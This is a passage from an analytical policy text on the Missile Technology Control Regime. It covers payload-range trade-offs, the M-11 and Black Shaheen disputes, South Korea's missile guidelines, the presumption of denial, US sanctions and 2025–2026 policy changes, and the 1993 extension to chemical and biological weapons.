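The longest argument over the trade-off rule concerned a Chinese missile, the M-11. According to Wolfsthal, China built it primarily for export, and its reported range was 280 km with a payload of 800 kg. China argued that the regime did not cover the missile because its range was under 300 km. The United States replied that the M-11 would fly more than 300 km with a payload of 500 kg.

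Physics supported the American position. Going from 280 km to 300 km takes only about 3.5% more speed. The invented missile had to shed 85 kg of payload for a slightly larger gain in range, and the M-11 could shed 300 kg before falling below the 500 kg threshold. Its structure and engine differ from those of the invented missile, but the margin is so wide that the differences hardly matter. China based its argument on its reading of a text that it had not helped to write and that did not yet define range.

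The classification mattered even when nobody exported a whole missile, because the US sanctions law also covers sales of parts for Category I missiles. Chinese firms selling M-11 parts to Pakistan were therefore exposed to sanctions if the missile was in Category I, but had a defence if it was not.

The United States imposed sanctions in June 1991 over missile transfers to Pakistan. During a visit by Secretary of State James Baker that November, China promised orally to observe the regime's Guidelines and parameters. Baker told reporters that Chinese officials had said the promise would cover the M-11. Wolfsthal dates the letter putting the promise in writing to February 1992. China's foreign minister, Qian Qichen, later dated the commitment to March, after the United States had lifted the sanctions, so the letter was probably conditional on their removal.

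In August 1993 the United States again imposed sanctions, this time on both Chinese and Pakistani entities. The State Department's *Joint US-PRC Statement on Missile Proliferation* (1994) describes the offence as the transfer of Category II items related to the M-11. The United States therefore found that China had transferred parts and equipment, but not that it had delivered complete missiles. China denied any violation.

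### "Inherent capability"

The two governments settled the matter in writing on 4 October 1994. The United States agreed to lift the 1993 sanctions on China, though not those on Pakistan. In return, China agreed not to export ground-to-ground missiles "inherently capable" of reaching 300 km with 500 kg. This complete ban was stricter than the MTCR, which lets partners approve Category I exports on rare occasions, but it was also narrower because it left out cruise missiles launched from aircraft or ships.

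According to the State Department's fact sheet, the new phrase means that the ban covers any missile with enough energy to carry 500 kg for 300 km or more, whatever payload and range its maker has demonstrated or advertised. The Annex already defined "capable of" in much the same way, so the phrase added little for the partners. It mattered because it got an outside supplier to accept their reading.

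It is unclear how firmly China accepted this. The joint statement uses the words "inherently capable" but does not define them; only the American fact sheet does. After the signing, Secretary of State Warren Christopher announced that China had accepted the American interpretation, but Qian did not mention inherent capability and presented the deal as a reaffirmation of the 1992 commitment (Christopher and Qian 1994, *The US and China*). Wolfsthal noted that no Chinese official had named the M-11 or conceded that the regime covered it, and he reported that American officials were privately worried about the omission.

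Christopher also stretched the concept by saying it covered any missile with the "inherent capability to be modified to meet the MTCR thresholds". That would include missiles that lack the energy to carry 500 kg for 300 km but could be rebuilt to do so. A great many small rockets could meet the threshold with longer tanks or an extra stage, so a licensing official would have no obvious limit to apply. The fact sheet's version is the better rule because it bases the calculation on the missile the buyer will receive.

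Better drafting in 1987 might not have prevented the dispute. Yanping Chen, writing in the same journal as Wolfsthal, had argued that the disagreements over definitions arose because China was absent from the original negotiations. Wolfsthal answered that China made its 1991 and 1992 commitments knowing that Washington counted the M-11 as covered, and transferred M-11 components anyway. He suggested that the transfers may have been a response to the American decision in 1992 to sell F-16 fighters to Taiwan, which fits the timing. The regime did not cover manned aircraft, which worried Beijing more than missiles did.

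Later events suggest that the dispute was never wholly about arithmetic. According to Bowen, reports in August 1996 revealed that China was still supplying blueprints and equipment for an M-11 factory in Pakistan. In November 2000 China promised not to help other states develop missiles "capable of delivering" 500 kg to 300 km. The Arms Control Association's *China Issues Missile Export Pledge; U.S. Says It Will Waive Sanctions* quotes the pledge, which does not mention the MTCR or include the word "inherently" in its definition. American writers kept the word, including the Congressional Research Service (2002), which used it to describe the regime's own threshold.

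### Missiles sold at 280 and 290 km

Some exporters offer missiles with both range and payload below the threshold. Russia offers the Iskander-E, the export version of a ballistic missile that its own army fires to about 500 km, with a range of 280 km and a payload of 480 kg. BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile made by an Indian-Russian joint venture, has an advertised range of 290 km and a warhead of 200 to 300 kg. These ranges are similar to the M-11's, but the payloads are already below 500 kg, so reducing them to gain range would not bring the missiles into Category I.

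| Missile | Advertised figures | Range with 500 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Invented missile | 278 km with 1,100 kg | 488 km |
| M-11 | 280 km with 800 kg | More than 300 km |
| Iskander-E | 280 km with 480 kg | A little under 280 km |
| BrahMos, export version | 290 km with 200–300 kg | Under 290 km, if it can carry the load |

A buyer can trade the M-11's spare payload for range, but the Iskander-E has no payload to spare, because raising its load to 500 kg shortens its range. If the advertised figures are the true limits of these missiles, neither the Iskander-E nor the export BrahMos meets the Category I test, even under the trade-off rule.

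They are not free of control, however. The Iskander-E should pass 300 km with a modest cut to its 480 kg payload, and BrahMos may do so too. Since the trade-off rule covers Item 19, a careful official would treat the Iskander-E, at least, as a Category II system. Its 280 km range therefore matters less legally than it appears to. The missile stays out of Category I because of its limited payload at that range.

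It is harder to tell whether the figures are true. Russia's own Iskander shows that the basic design can fly much farther, and an outsider cannot tell from a brochure whether the export version has a weaker motor, less propellant or merely different software. The Annex's definition of range ignores operating restrictions, so a weaker motor would lower the missile's range under that definition but a software limit would not. The stated figures are also close to the threshold. If the Iskander-E's stated range with 480 kg were about a tenth too low, the missile would almost certainly carry 500 kg for 300 km.

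India extended the range of its BrahMos missile after joining the MTCR in June 2016. Until then, Russia, an MTCR member since 1995, had been helping a non-member build the missile, which gave both countries a reason to keep its range below 300 km. In March 2017, less than nine months after joining, India tested a version with a range of more than 400 km, and it has since worked on versions with longer ranges. This speed suggests that the original design had some range in reserve, though it does not show how much. The export version kept its stated range of 290 km, including for the sale India agreed with the Philippines in 2022.

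Membership made it politically easier for Russia to approve its contributions to the longer missile, but it did not give India a legal right to that missile. The MTCR's *Guidelines for Transfer* apply to exports to any destination, including partners, so Russia still had to judge its contributions under the same text. The longer BrahMos is also harder to classify under the trade-off rule. A missile that carries 300 kg past 400 km might be able to carry 500 kg for 300 km if its body has room, and an official would have to calculate whether it could.

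### South Korea's written scale

The MTCR sets one combination of payload and range, and officials must allow for trading one against the other. The United States and South Korea eventually specified several combinations in their missile guidelines, a bilateral agreement separate from the MTCR. The guidelines limited what South Korea could develop for itself as well as what it could export.

Under the first version, in 1979, South Korea agreed not to develop missiles with ranges above 180 km and received American components and technology in return. According to Bowen, the two governments saw this as the longest range the country needed to defend itself. By 1995, according to Bowen and Porteous, South Korea was considering using MTCR membership as grounds for leaving the agreement. The United States worried about how China, North Korea and Japan would react. By 1997 the two sides broadly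 agreed on a 300 km limit but still disagreed about how much of its programme South Korea would have to open to American inspection.

| Year | Limits on South Korean ballistic missiles |
|---|---|
| 1979 | 180 km with 500 kg |
| 2001 | 300 km with 500 kg |
| 2012 | 800 km with 500 kg, 550 km with 1,000 kg, or 300 km with 2,000 kg |
| 2017 | 800 km, with no limit on payload |
| 2020 | Unchanged, but South Korea could use solid fuel in space launchers |
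| 2021 | None, because the two governments ended the guidelines |

The 2001 limits matched the Category I threshold, and South Korea joined the MTCR in the same year. The 2012 revision introduced the sliding scale, which let South Korea build heavier warheads if it accepted shorter ranges. It separately raised the payload limit for long-range drones from 500 kg to 2,500 kg.

The three ballistic missile limits of 2012 lie close to the payload-range curve of a single missile. A hypothetical rocket about 50% heavier than the one above, with the same exhaust speed and losses, would fly about 798 km with 500 kg, 553 km with 1,000 kg and 297 km with 2,000 kg. A missile built to the limit at one payload therefore could not secretly exceed the limit at another by much. This is an advantage over a single pair of payload and range limits, which a designer can satisfy with a heavy warhead while keeping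 range in reserve.

The scale lasted only five years. After North Korea's sixth nuclear test in September 2017, the two presidents agreed to drop the payload limit and keep the range at 800 km. This also weakened the range limit. By the same equations, a rocket able to carry 2,000 kg for 800 km would fly well over 1,000 km with 500 kg, so South Korea could now build a missile that complied with the limit when carrying a heavy warhead and exceeded it with a light one. Washington presumably accepted this because it trusted South Korea and wanted stronger deterrence against the North. Even a precise written scale works only as long as both governments want the limit it sets.

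### Small designs, low figures and later changes

If a missile cannot carry 500 kg for 300 km however its payload is traded for range, the trade-off rule does not move it into Category I. Its maker has complied with the threshold, even if the company chose a range of 280 km because of the limit. The buyer receives a weaker weapon, which is what the regime's founders wanted. Governments can still refuse the sale under Category II, or because they think the buyer wants the missile for weapons of mass destruction.

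The trade-off rule is meant for sellers who understate a missile's performance. Often the seller's figure is accurate but measured under conditions that keep it low, as with the M-11's heavy warhead. France and Britain used a favourable altitude when they sold the Black Shaheen, a version of the Storm Shadow cruise missile, to the United Arab Emirates. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2020) reports that they calculated its range at sea level and got less than 300 km, while the United States calculated it at altitude, where the air is thinner, and got more than 400 km. The trade-off rule did not settle that case because the dispute was about flight profile, not payload. In 2002 the partners standardised how they calculate a cruise missile's range.

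False figures are harder to deal with. The rule specifies the calculation, but an official still needs the missile's masses and exhaust speed, and small errors in them matter. If the invented missile's exhaust speed were 5% higher than its maker claimed, its range with 500 kg would be about 557 km instead of 488 km, an increase of 14%. The same increase would put a missile with a calculated range of 280 km above the 300 km threshold. The seller's government may have the real test data, but other governments have to rely on intelligence or on watching a test.

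The rule mostly doesn't cover modifications made after a sale. An official can allow for a lighter warhead before approving an export, because the missile already has the energy to carry it farther. But the Guidelines rely on the buyer's promises to prevent later changes such as longer tanks, new engines and extra stages. If a transfer could contribute to a delivery system for weapons of mass destruction, the buyer's government must give assurances that nobody will modify or copy the items without the supplier's consent. The supplier has to discover a breach before it can respond, and by then it may have little left to withhold. Iraq, for example, was rebuilding its Scuds long after the Soviet Union had delivered them.

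## What the strong presumption of denial requires

A missile that can carry 500 kg for 300 km falls into Category I, but officials must still determine whether they may export it. Paragraph 2 of the MTCR Guidelines governs that question. It sets a very strict rule but lets each government decide how to apply that rule.

### Paragraph 2, clause by clause

The partners promise restraint in exporting anything in the Annex and consider each application individually. For Category I transfers, they promise "particular restraint" and a strong presumption to deny, "regardless of their purpose". So a government cannot drop the presumption just because the buyer wants a rocket motor for a weather satellite or will put only conventional warheads on its missiles.

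Purpose still matters at a later stage. End use is one of six factors that officials weigh in any application, so a peaceful use can help a case that is already exceptional. The other factors are:

- concerns about the spread of weapons of mass destruction
- the capabilities and aims of the buyer's missile and space programmes
- how much the item could add to a delivery system for such weapons
- relevant multilateral agreements
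- the risk of terrorists obtaining the item

The listed factors do not include the buyer's need to defend itself or its alliance with the seller. The list is not exhaustive, however, so a government may still weigh an alliance.

A government may approve a Category I export only on "rare occasions". The partners have never specified in the Guidelines how many that allows. The text also doesn't specify whether a hundred missiles delivered over ten years count as one occasion or many, or whether occasions are counted per buyer or per supplier.

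Even on the rare occasions when a supplier may export a Category I item, one of the two conditions it has to meet is obtaining binding undertakings from the buyer's government. Besides the promises about modifying and copying, these bar the buyer from passing on the item, copies of it or anything derived from it. For Category II, "appropriate assurances" are enough, and the supplier needs them only if the export could contribute to a delivery system for weapons of mass destruction. A Category I buyer is therefore bound to its supplier, although the supplier's own promise to the other partners is only political.

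The supplier must also take responsibility for "all steps necessary" to keep the item to its stated use. If a government takes this literally, it must answer for what the buyer does years after delivery. The Guidelines do not list the steps, but they might include inspections, regular counts of the missiles, or servicing them in the supplier's own country. A government that could do none of these would have a good reason to refuse the transfer.

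Paragraph 2 ends by reserving the decision to each government's "sole and sovereign judgement". In practice, a partner can declare a rare occasion without anyone's permission and without proving to the others that it has met the conditions. A partner that objects to a sale can take it up with the seller or raise it at the plenary, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes.

### The ban on factories

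Production facilities for Category I items are the exception to the strong presumption of denial. Governments will not authorise their export "until further notice", whatever assurances the buyer gives. In *Biden Administration Loosens Missile-Related Export Policy*, former State Department official Vann Van Diepen calls this the regime's only absolute prohibition.

The Guidelines give no reason for the ban, but an obvious one is that a government that sells a missile factory loses control over how many missiles are made. If it sells ten missiles, it can count them later, but a promise not to make copies means almost nothing once the buyer has the factory. The buyer also no longer depends on the supplier for spare parts.

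The ban on exporting production facilities does not cover know-how. On rare occasions, a partner may export blueprints and training for a Category I missile under the same conditions as the missile. The Guidelines call for as much scrutiny of design and production technology as of equipment, but a buyer with good machine shops may need the blueprints more than the production facilities.

### Between a prohibition and an ordinary review

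| Export | Starting point | What could lead to approval |
|---|---|---|
| Category I production facilities | Refusal | Nothing, unless the partners lift the ban |
| Other Category I items | Refusal | A rare occasion, binding undertakings from the buyer's government, and the supplier's responsibility for end use |
| Most Category II items | No default | A favourable view of the six factors, with assurances where needed |

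Officials review Category I applications case by case, as they do other applications. The only difference is that they refuse Category I applications by default and make exceptions only under certain conditions.

Under the MTCR, the government that wants to make a sale also decides whether the case is exceptional enough to overturn the presumption of denial. In court, a judge would decide whether one side had produced enough evidence to do that. Because the MTCR has no judge, the strength of the presumption depends heavily on the government's internal procedures and on who has to approve the sale.

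The United States long treated the strong presumption of denial as close to a prohibition. Pranay Vaddi and Ola Craft, who had both recently served on the National Security Council, write in CSIS's *Revising Missile Controls Is Necessary to Help Allies* (2025) that reviews were slow and usually ended in refusal. Companies and foreign governments concluded that the United States had a "de facto policy of denial" and that preparing an application was not worth the money. If so, the number of refusals understates the rule's effect, because many proposals never reached an official.

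### Britain's Trident missiles

The American supply of Trident missiles to Britain is an example of an approved transfer. Trident has a range of more than 7,000 km, and Britain arms it with nuclear warheads. It therefore easily meets the Category I test and also falls under the separate presumption against transferring missiles intended to deliver weapons of mass destruction. The Guidelines make no exception for established nuclear powers.

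The case for approval is nonetheless strong by the regime's own criteria. Britain has had nuclear weapons since 1952, so the missiles do not help create a new nuclear state. Britain and the United States signed a sales agreement for the earlier Polaris missile in 1963 and later extended it to Trident. The United States also knows unusually well what happens to the missiles, because Britain draws them from a shared stock that the US Navy maintains in Georgia. The stated end use is nuclear deterrence, and the United States can be fairly sure that Britain keeps to it.

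Trident is a weak test of the presumption, though, because the founders had left this older arrangement alone. Van Diepen reports that from 1993 American policy was not to encourage partners' own military missile programmes unless the United States had supported them before 1987. In practice this limited its help to the British and French strategic programmes. Officials were honouring an old commitment and did not have to decide whether a new buyer deserved an exception.

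### Black Shaheen

In 1998, France announced the sale of the Black Shaheen, the export version of Storm Shadow, to the United Arab Emirates. The journalist Douglas Barrie reported that, while the sale was still an offer, sources close to several MTCR partners feared it would break the Category I rule "at least in spirit".

The United States objected that the missile was in Category I and that France should therefore presume against the sale. France and Britain relied on their calculation of its range at sea level. In *Storm Shadow, Saudi & the MTCR* (2011), a post on Arms Control Wonk, the analyst Jeffrey Lewis writes that the missile flies a more efficient, high-altitude profile. He cites a US Air Force intelligence centre that put its range above 250 miles (about 400 km). He had also seen reports that the manufacturer reduced the fuel load to bring the missile closer to the limit. The original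 Storm Shadow flies about 500 km.

The governments argued in public about range, and the payload is harder to establish. Lewis says the American objection rested on the full test of 500 kg and 300 km, so Washington must have thought the missile met both parts. A forum post by Parry Brima, quoting older published material, gives the European version a range of 400 km with a 400 kg warhead. This is poor evidence, but if the warhead figure is right, France could have argued that the missile did not carry 500 kg.

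The trade-off rule makes that argument doubtful. Storm Shadow weighs about 1,300 kg at launch. Another 100 kg of payload would raise the weight to 1,400 kg, and for a given amount of fuel the range would fall roughly in proportion:

400 km × (1,300 ÷ 1,400) ≈ 370 km

That is still well above 300 km. France would have had to show that the body had no room for the extra load or could not bear it.

France and Britain said that the sale complied with the rules because the missile fell short of the range threshold, so there was no Category I presumption to overcome. They did not claim that the sale was a rare occasion. A government that wants to make a sale will usually prefer this route, because if it wins the argument over classification, it does not have to call the buyer exceptional or take responsibility for how the buyer uses the missile.

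The partners' 2002 definition of range made this harder. In comments to congressional auditors that Lewis quotes, the State Department acknowledged that the definitions had affected how well the controls worked in the past. It expected the new ones to help settle technical disputes.

British officials told their American counterparts in October 2006 that an upgrade of Saudi Arabia's Tornado aircraft would probably include missiles like the Black Shaheen, which had been sold to the Emirates. Lewis concluded that Britain and Saudi Arabia reached a deal in late 2009, though neither had confirmed it when he wrote. He relied on a photograph, an interview with a Saudi officer and a company's remarks to investors. A missile with the Black Shaheen's range would now plainly exceed the 300 km threshold, so Britain would have needed either to make an exception or to argue that the payload was below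 500 kg. A British official had told Barrie that approval would have to come from the highest level, meaning the prime minister, which suggests that the government treated the case as unusual.

Lewis was struck by the lack of protest. Although he did not expect Saudi Arabia to put nuclear weapons on the missile, he worried that one disputed sale had become the model for another, while Lockheed Martin could not sell its own comparable missile because of rules its European competitors ignored.

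### The American sanctions law

The United States could only protest to France, but it could sanction suppliers outside the regime under a 1990 law that Congress passed as part of the annual defence bill. The law requires the president to impose sanctions if a supplier knowingly trades in Annex items and the trade helps build Category I missiles in a country outside the regime.

The US penalty depends on the item's category under the regime. A supplier of Category II items loses US government contracts and export licences connected with missile technology for two years. A supplier of Category I items loses all US government contracts, along with licences for arms and other controlled goods, for at least two years. If the president finds that the transfer contributed substantially to a missile programme, the law also bans imports of the supplier's products into the United States. The president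 can waive the penalties on national security grounds.

Congress thereby set penalties for trade in items on a list that many of the firms' governments had never accepted. The 1993 sanctions over China's M-11 missile carried the lighter penalty because they concerned Category II items, but China still negotiated to have them lifted. The harm from sanctions depends on how much business a firm does with the United States, so a state laboratory that buys nothing American has little to lose.

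American officials still penalise suppliers on these grounds. In an article that MEMRI, a research institute in Washington, carried in January 2025, an India-based researcher wrote that the United States imposed one set of sanctions over Pakistan's missiles because the targets had transferred MTCR-controlled equipment and technology to Category I programmes in a country outside the regime. The United States also has other legal tools, such as the executive order on weapons proliferation that it used against four Pakistani entities in December 2024. Davenport and Kimball (2025) report in *U.S. Says Pakistan Developing Long-Range Missiles* that a White House official then warned of large Pakistani rocket motors that could eventually bring the United States within range. Pakistan had evidently kept building through more than thirty years of American sanctions.

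The law exempted sales that a partner had approved, so it did not apply to the Black Shaheen sale. Congress had put pressure on those outside the regime and left exceptions made by its members to be handled through diplomacy.

### The American rule of 1993 and the memorandum of 2025

For three decades the United States held itself to a stricter standard than paragraph 2 required. Under its September 1993 policy, according to Van Diepen, it made no Category I exports to countries outside the MTCR, although the Guidelines allowed them on rare occasions. The Congressional Research Service lists only MTCR partners (Britain, France, Germany and Italy) as buyers of American Category I drones.

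President Biden changed the policy on 3 January 2025, seventeen days before he left office, in a national security memorandum, NSM-28. The White House said the change was meant to strengthen allies and the American arms industry, and cited AUKUS, the defence partnership with Australia and Britain, as an example.

| Issue | Policy of 1993 | Memorandum of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Category I exports to countries outside the MTCR | None | Apparently possible for selected countries with strong export controls |
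| Help for partners' own military missile programmes | Only programmes that the United States had supported before 1987 | Possible for selected partners |
| Help for military missile programmes outside the MTCR | None, apart from the Arrow, an anti-missile system developed with Israel | No change in the general policy |
| Category I production facilities | Banned | Banned, but in narrower words |

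The memorandum also eased support for foreign space launchers. *Biden Loosens Missile Technology Export Controls* (Flatoff, 2025) also presents it as a loosening of the 1993 policy. The administration had a sound defence in the text of paragraph 2. It had kept the presumption and told officials in advance which buyers might qualify for a rare occasion, a judgement the Guidelines leave to each government.

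It is uncertain how far the change extends beyond the regime's members. The White House fact sheet offers flexibility to "certain partners", which could mean members of the regime or friendly countries in general. Van Diepen reads it the second way and thinks the old prohibition on exports to non-members is gone. But the same fact sheet keeps a general policy against helping non-members develop or acquire Category I military missiles. A general policy can have exceptions, so the two statements are consistent if the administration meant to allow a few. AUKUS did not need the change to cover non-members, since all three of its members belong to the MTCR.

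The fact sheet is also loosely worded on factories. It excludes transfers of "complete production facilities" with everything needed to produce a Category I system independently. The Guidelines ban is wider because the Annex's definition of a production facility includes installations that serve only one phase of production. The ban therefore covers a plant that casts rocket motors but cannot assemble a missile, even though such a plant doesn't fit the White House's description. Van Diepen takes the memorandum to reaffirm the full ban, and the White House promised to act consistently with the Guidelines, but an official who read only the fact sheet could easily think the ban was narrower.

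### Whether other suppliers will claim the same discretion

Van Diepen accepts that the administration would defend its change as a use of national discretion, but he objects that other governments have the same discretion. If Washington may decide that its friends are safe buyers, another supplier may decide the same about its own friends, some of whom are or will become American adversaries. American diplomats would then find it harder to oppose such exports. He expects them to go ahead, especially under the label of space launch technology. He also warns that American help will build up foreign companies that compete with American ones.

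Vaddi and Craft reply that allies now need these weapons. They argue that countries such as South Korea and Taiwan, which are close to nuclear-armed rivals and doubt American protection, have less reason to build a bomb if they have enough conventional missiles. The founders of the MTCR assumed the opposite, that a missile would make a nuclear weapon more usable and so more attractive. Vaddi and Craft add that the war in Ukraine used up long-range weapons faster than Western factories could replace them, and that restrictions on sharing missile technology made the shortage worse.

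They answer the objection about precedent by arguing that North Korea and Iran have not waited for an American example. Allies already have strong export controls, and the prospect of getting American technology gives them a reason to tighten these, as Australia and Britain did for AUKUS. Other safeguards remain in force, including separate agreements between governments on protecting sensitive technology.

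This argument is persuasive about need but less so about precedent. North Korea will sell missiles regardless of what Washington does, but Van Diepen worries mainly about governments that American diplomats might still talk out of a sale. The Storm Shadow case gives him some support, since a missile that France sold over American objections became the starting point for a British sale to a neighbouring state. The claim that missiles keep allies from wanting nuclear weapons also assumes that the allies' politics will not change. If a government later decided it wanted nuclear weapons, it would already own a missile that might carry its first one. Vaddi and Craft are also defending a policy of the administration in which they served.

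The argument from national discretion predates the memorandum. The American official whose speech the New Paradigms Forum published had already presented the 2020 drone policy as a national approach to implementing the presumption. In the same period, CSIS published a paper calling for a "fundamental reassessment" of the presumption against missile exports in general.

### After the strategy of August 2026

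When the memorandum appeared, nobody knew whether the incoming Trump administration would keep it. The administration indicated its direction in August 2026 in the White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), which some press reports described as a defence industrial strategy. The strategy did not relax the rules for missiles. Its one sentence on the national MTCR policy says that further reforms "may be appropriate" so that close allies can contribute more, with adequate protections. It also tells agencies to look for ways to streamline arms export controls, but it sets no deadline and names no missile or buyer. The only completed easing it describes dates from January 2026 and concerns drones.

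Pressure from outside the government for further reform is growing. The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative research institute in Washington, wants an inner circle of close allies to have easier access to American arms. It also wants the United States to keep sovereignty over its arms sales, including under the MTCR, and to discard understandings that no longer serve it. The United States Studies Centre in Sydney wrote in 2026 that the MTCR remained a particular barrier to missile cooperation despite the recent reforms, and it recommended making more missiles in Australia. An American-supplied plant in Australia for missiles above the threshold would fall under the MTCR's ban on transferring production facilities, which has no exception for rare occasions.

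On 1 October 2026 the State Department proposed a broad revision of its arms export rules. The National Law Review's *Proposed Rule on Broad Revisions to ITAR and its U.S. Munitions List* describes list changes for guns, aircraft equipment, protective eyewear and submersibles, but none for missiles. The proposal would also release more ordinary components from arms controls, even those designed for a weapon. That could make some missile parts easier to export, but it would not change the presumption against exporting complete Category I missiles.

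## The 1993 extension to chemical and biological weapons

The Category I presumption depends on how much a missile can carry and how far. In January 1993 the partners added a second strong presumption of denial, which depends on what the buyer intends to put on the missile. The 500 kg limit came from an estimate of how much a new nuclear state's first bomb would weigh, and chemical and biological weapons have no comparable minimum.

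### Why a weight limit fails for light agents

A nuclear bomb needs a minimum amount of fissile material to explode, along with the explosives and casing that compress it. A state that cannot make the whole device light enough for a small missile cannot load just part of it and get a smaller nuclear explosion.

A chemical or biological payload has no substantial minimum weight. Half as much nerve agent, spread equally well, contaminates roughly half the area. Biological agents are even more potent, and an infectious dose of anthrax weighs far less than a milligram. The MTCR's *Other Rocket and UAV Systems*, a chapter from an older handbook for export officials, gives the lack of a substantial minimum as the reason for controlling missiles that carry less than 500 kg.

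A light payload may not be effective. The weapon has to release droplets or particles of the right size at the right height, and wind or sunlight can ruin the attack. Chemical agents in particular are needed in large quantities to kill many people across a city. But officials cannot use these difficulties to set a weight below which a missile is safe to sell.

### After the Gulf War

Some governments had wanted broader controls before the war. Ozga records that in May 1989 the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Victor Karpov, favoured lowering the thresholds to 200 kg and 150 km. When Australia joined in July 1990, its ministers said they wanted to control missiles regardless of the warhead they carried.

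Iraq's missile attacks in early 1991 made the matter urgent. When the White House (1991) announced wider American export controls on 7 March, it cited Iraq's Scuds and Iraq's use of chemical weapons against its own citizens. Less than two weeks later, at the partners' meeting in Tokyo, Canada recommended changing the Annex to take account of the different payloads and ranges that suit chemical and biological weapons. In November, Reginald Bartholomew, a senior State Department official, told the partners that the attacks on civilians had "brought home to all of us" the nature of the threat (*U.S. Urges Vigilance Against Missile Proliferation*, 1991).

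The war changed which warheads the partners worried about. It did not expose a gap in the 500 kg limit, because the Scud was already a Category I missile.

MTCR members could respond by lowering the thresholds or by asking what a buyer wanted a missile for. At their November 1991 meeting, according to the MTCR's press release, they agreed that it was desirable to cover missiles for all weapons of mass destruction. Ozga writes that they rejected lower thresholds. She doesn't give their reasons, but she notes elsewhere that members regularly sold smaller missiles to non-members, so lower thresholds would have reduced their trade. In April 1992 their technical experts met in Rome and drew up criteria for telling peaceful imports from weapons programmes, which became known as the "intent test".

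### Agreed in 1992, adopted in 1993

Official accounts differ on the date of the extension. The MTCR's October 1996 press release dates it to 1992, and its November 1997 release dates it to 1993.

The 1992 and 1993 dates refer to different steps, and 1993 is the better date for the rule itself. The MTCR's *6th Plenary Meeting, Oslo, Norway, 29 June* (1992) records that the partners agreed to amend the Guidelines. In Hansard's *HC Deb 14 January 1993 vol 216 c775W* (1993), the British minister Douglas Hogg reported that the partners then settled the technical details and formally adopted the revised text on 7 January 1993. According to the MTCR's *7th Plenary Meeting, Canberra, Australia, 8* (1993), all partners had implemented the Oslo decision by that day.

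### The two texts compared

Each partner publishes the Guidelines in its own name. The table compares the versions the U.S. government issued in 1987 and 1993.

| Paragraph | April 1987 | January 1993 |
|---|---|---|
| Opening statement | Concerns missiles that exceed a stated payload and range | Concerns missiles, with no mention of payload or range |
| 1, purpose | To limit nuclear proliferation | To limit the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons |
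| 1, space programmes | Not a target unless they could contribute to nuclear delivery systems | Not a target unless they could contribute to delivery systems for any of the three |
| 1, scope | Equipment and technology for missiles above the stated payload and range | The same, plus all unmanned systems capable of delivering weapons of mass destruction |
| 2, Category I | Strong presumption of denial | The same, "regardless of their purpose" |
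| 2, intended use | No provision | Strong presumption of denial for any Annex item, and any missile, that the government judges to be for delivering weapons of mass destruction |
| 2, factories and rare occasions | A ban on exporting Category I factories, and strict conditions for other Category I exports | No change |
| 3, factors to weigh | Five, two of which mention nuclear weapons | The same five, with those two widened to all weapons of mass destruction |
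| 4, design and production technology | As much scrutiny as the equipment itself | No change |
| 5, buyer's assurances | Required if the export could contribute to a nuclear delivery system | Required if it could contribute to a delivery system for any weapon of mass destruction |
| 6 and 7 | Exchange of information; an invitation to other states to adhere | No change |

Most of the edits replace "nuclear" with a broader term, but the two additions to paragraph 2 matter more. From 1993, a buyer's purpose could create a presumption of denial even for a missile far below the Category I threshold. Category I missiles still faced a presumption of denial whatever the buyer's purpose.

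Ozga reports that in August 1993 the State Department wanted instead to turn the regime into "an intent-based agreement" resembling the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Several senators objected to the wider policy behind the idea, because new members might export ballistic missile technology under the label of peaceful space launch.

### Small missiles did not become Category I

The extension did not put every missile into Category I, though it is easy to misread that way because the Oslo statement extended the regime to missiles "capable of delivering" biological and chemical weapons. Almost any missile or drone could carry some quantity of an agent, so a presumption based on capability would have applied to nearly all the partners' missile exports.

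The 1993 text uses "capable" only in paragraph 1, to describe the regime's scope. The second presumption, in paragraph 2, applies when a government judges that the items "are intended to be used" for delivering weapons of mass destruction. The partners left the Annex unchanged that January and kept the 500 kg and 300 km thresholds. The previous July, a US Commerce Department official had said that the extension would not significantly affect the technical limits on his department's control list, and that the department would change its licensing policy instead.

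Summaries written later in the 1990s can mislead too. Ozga describes the change as a restriction on selling any missile to a country thought to be developing weapons of mass destruction, but the text concerns how the missile would be used, not the buyer's record itself. Bowen writes that the regime's focus became the recipient's intention, whatever the missile's range and payload. This is true only of the second presumption, since a missile able to carry 500 kg for 300 km stayed in Category I regardless of the recipient.

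A small missile that a government judges is meant to deliver chemical weapons therefore faces a strong presumption of denial but does not change category. The "rare occasions" rule and the ban on exporting factories still apply only to Category I.

### Item 19

The partners also added smaller long-range missiles to the Annex under Item 19, which covers complete rockets and UAVs that can fly at least 300 km but fall outside Item 1. Item 19 sets no minimum payload and belongs to Category II, so it creates no presumption of denial by itself. The partners approved it in November 1991 and brought it into force on 1 July 1993.

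Item 20 took effect on the same day. It covers rocket stages and motors that suit Item 19 systems but not Category I missiles. The motors have a total impulse of at least 841,000 newton-seconds but less than 1.1 million, where Item 2 begins. At an exhaust speed of 2,750 m/s, that range corresponds to about 306 to 400 kg of propellant.

Before July 1993, the Annex listed many of the parts for a missile that could fly 300 km or more but could not carry 500 kg that far, but it had no entry for the complete missile. For the first half of that year, the sentence on intended use was the only rule written for such a missile as a whole. Item 19 made that sentence easier to apply, because an exporter has to request a licence for a listed missile, which gives officials a reason to ask who the buyer is and why it wants the missile.

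### Capability and intention

| | Capability test | Intention test |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Can the system carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km? | Is the item meant to deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons? |
| What it covers | Complete rockets and UAVs, with related tests for their main subsystems | Anything in the Annex, and any missile outside it |
| Evidence | Masses, fuel, engine performance and flight tests | Intelligence about the buyer's weapons, purchases and plans |
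| Effect of a different buyer | None | May reverse the answer |
| What could change the answer after a sale | Rebuilding the missile | A new decision by the buyer's government |
| Consequence | Strong presumption of denial, the "rare occasions" conditions and a ban on exporting factories | Strong presumption of denial |

An engineer with the right data can apply the capability test without knowing anything about the buyer. The M-11 dispute showed this advantage, because anyone with China's sales figures could see that the missile had spare payload capacity. The intention test requires a government to weigh "all available, persuasive information", and the Guidelines do not say how strong that information must be. Some of it will be secret, so an official may be unable to show an exporter, or even an ally, why the government refused an export.

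Other governments also need intelligence to apply the capability test if a seller hides a missile's true fuel load. But the fuel load is a physical fact, whereas a buyer may not have decided how to use the missile when the sale takes place.

### Three applications

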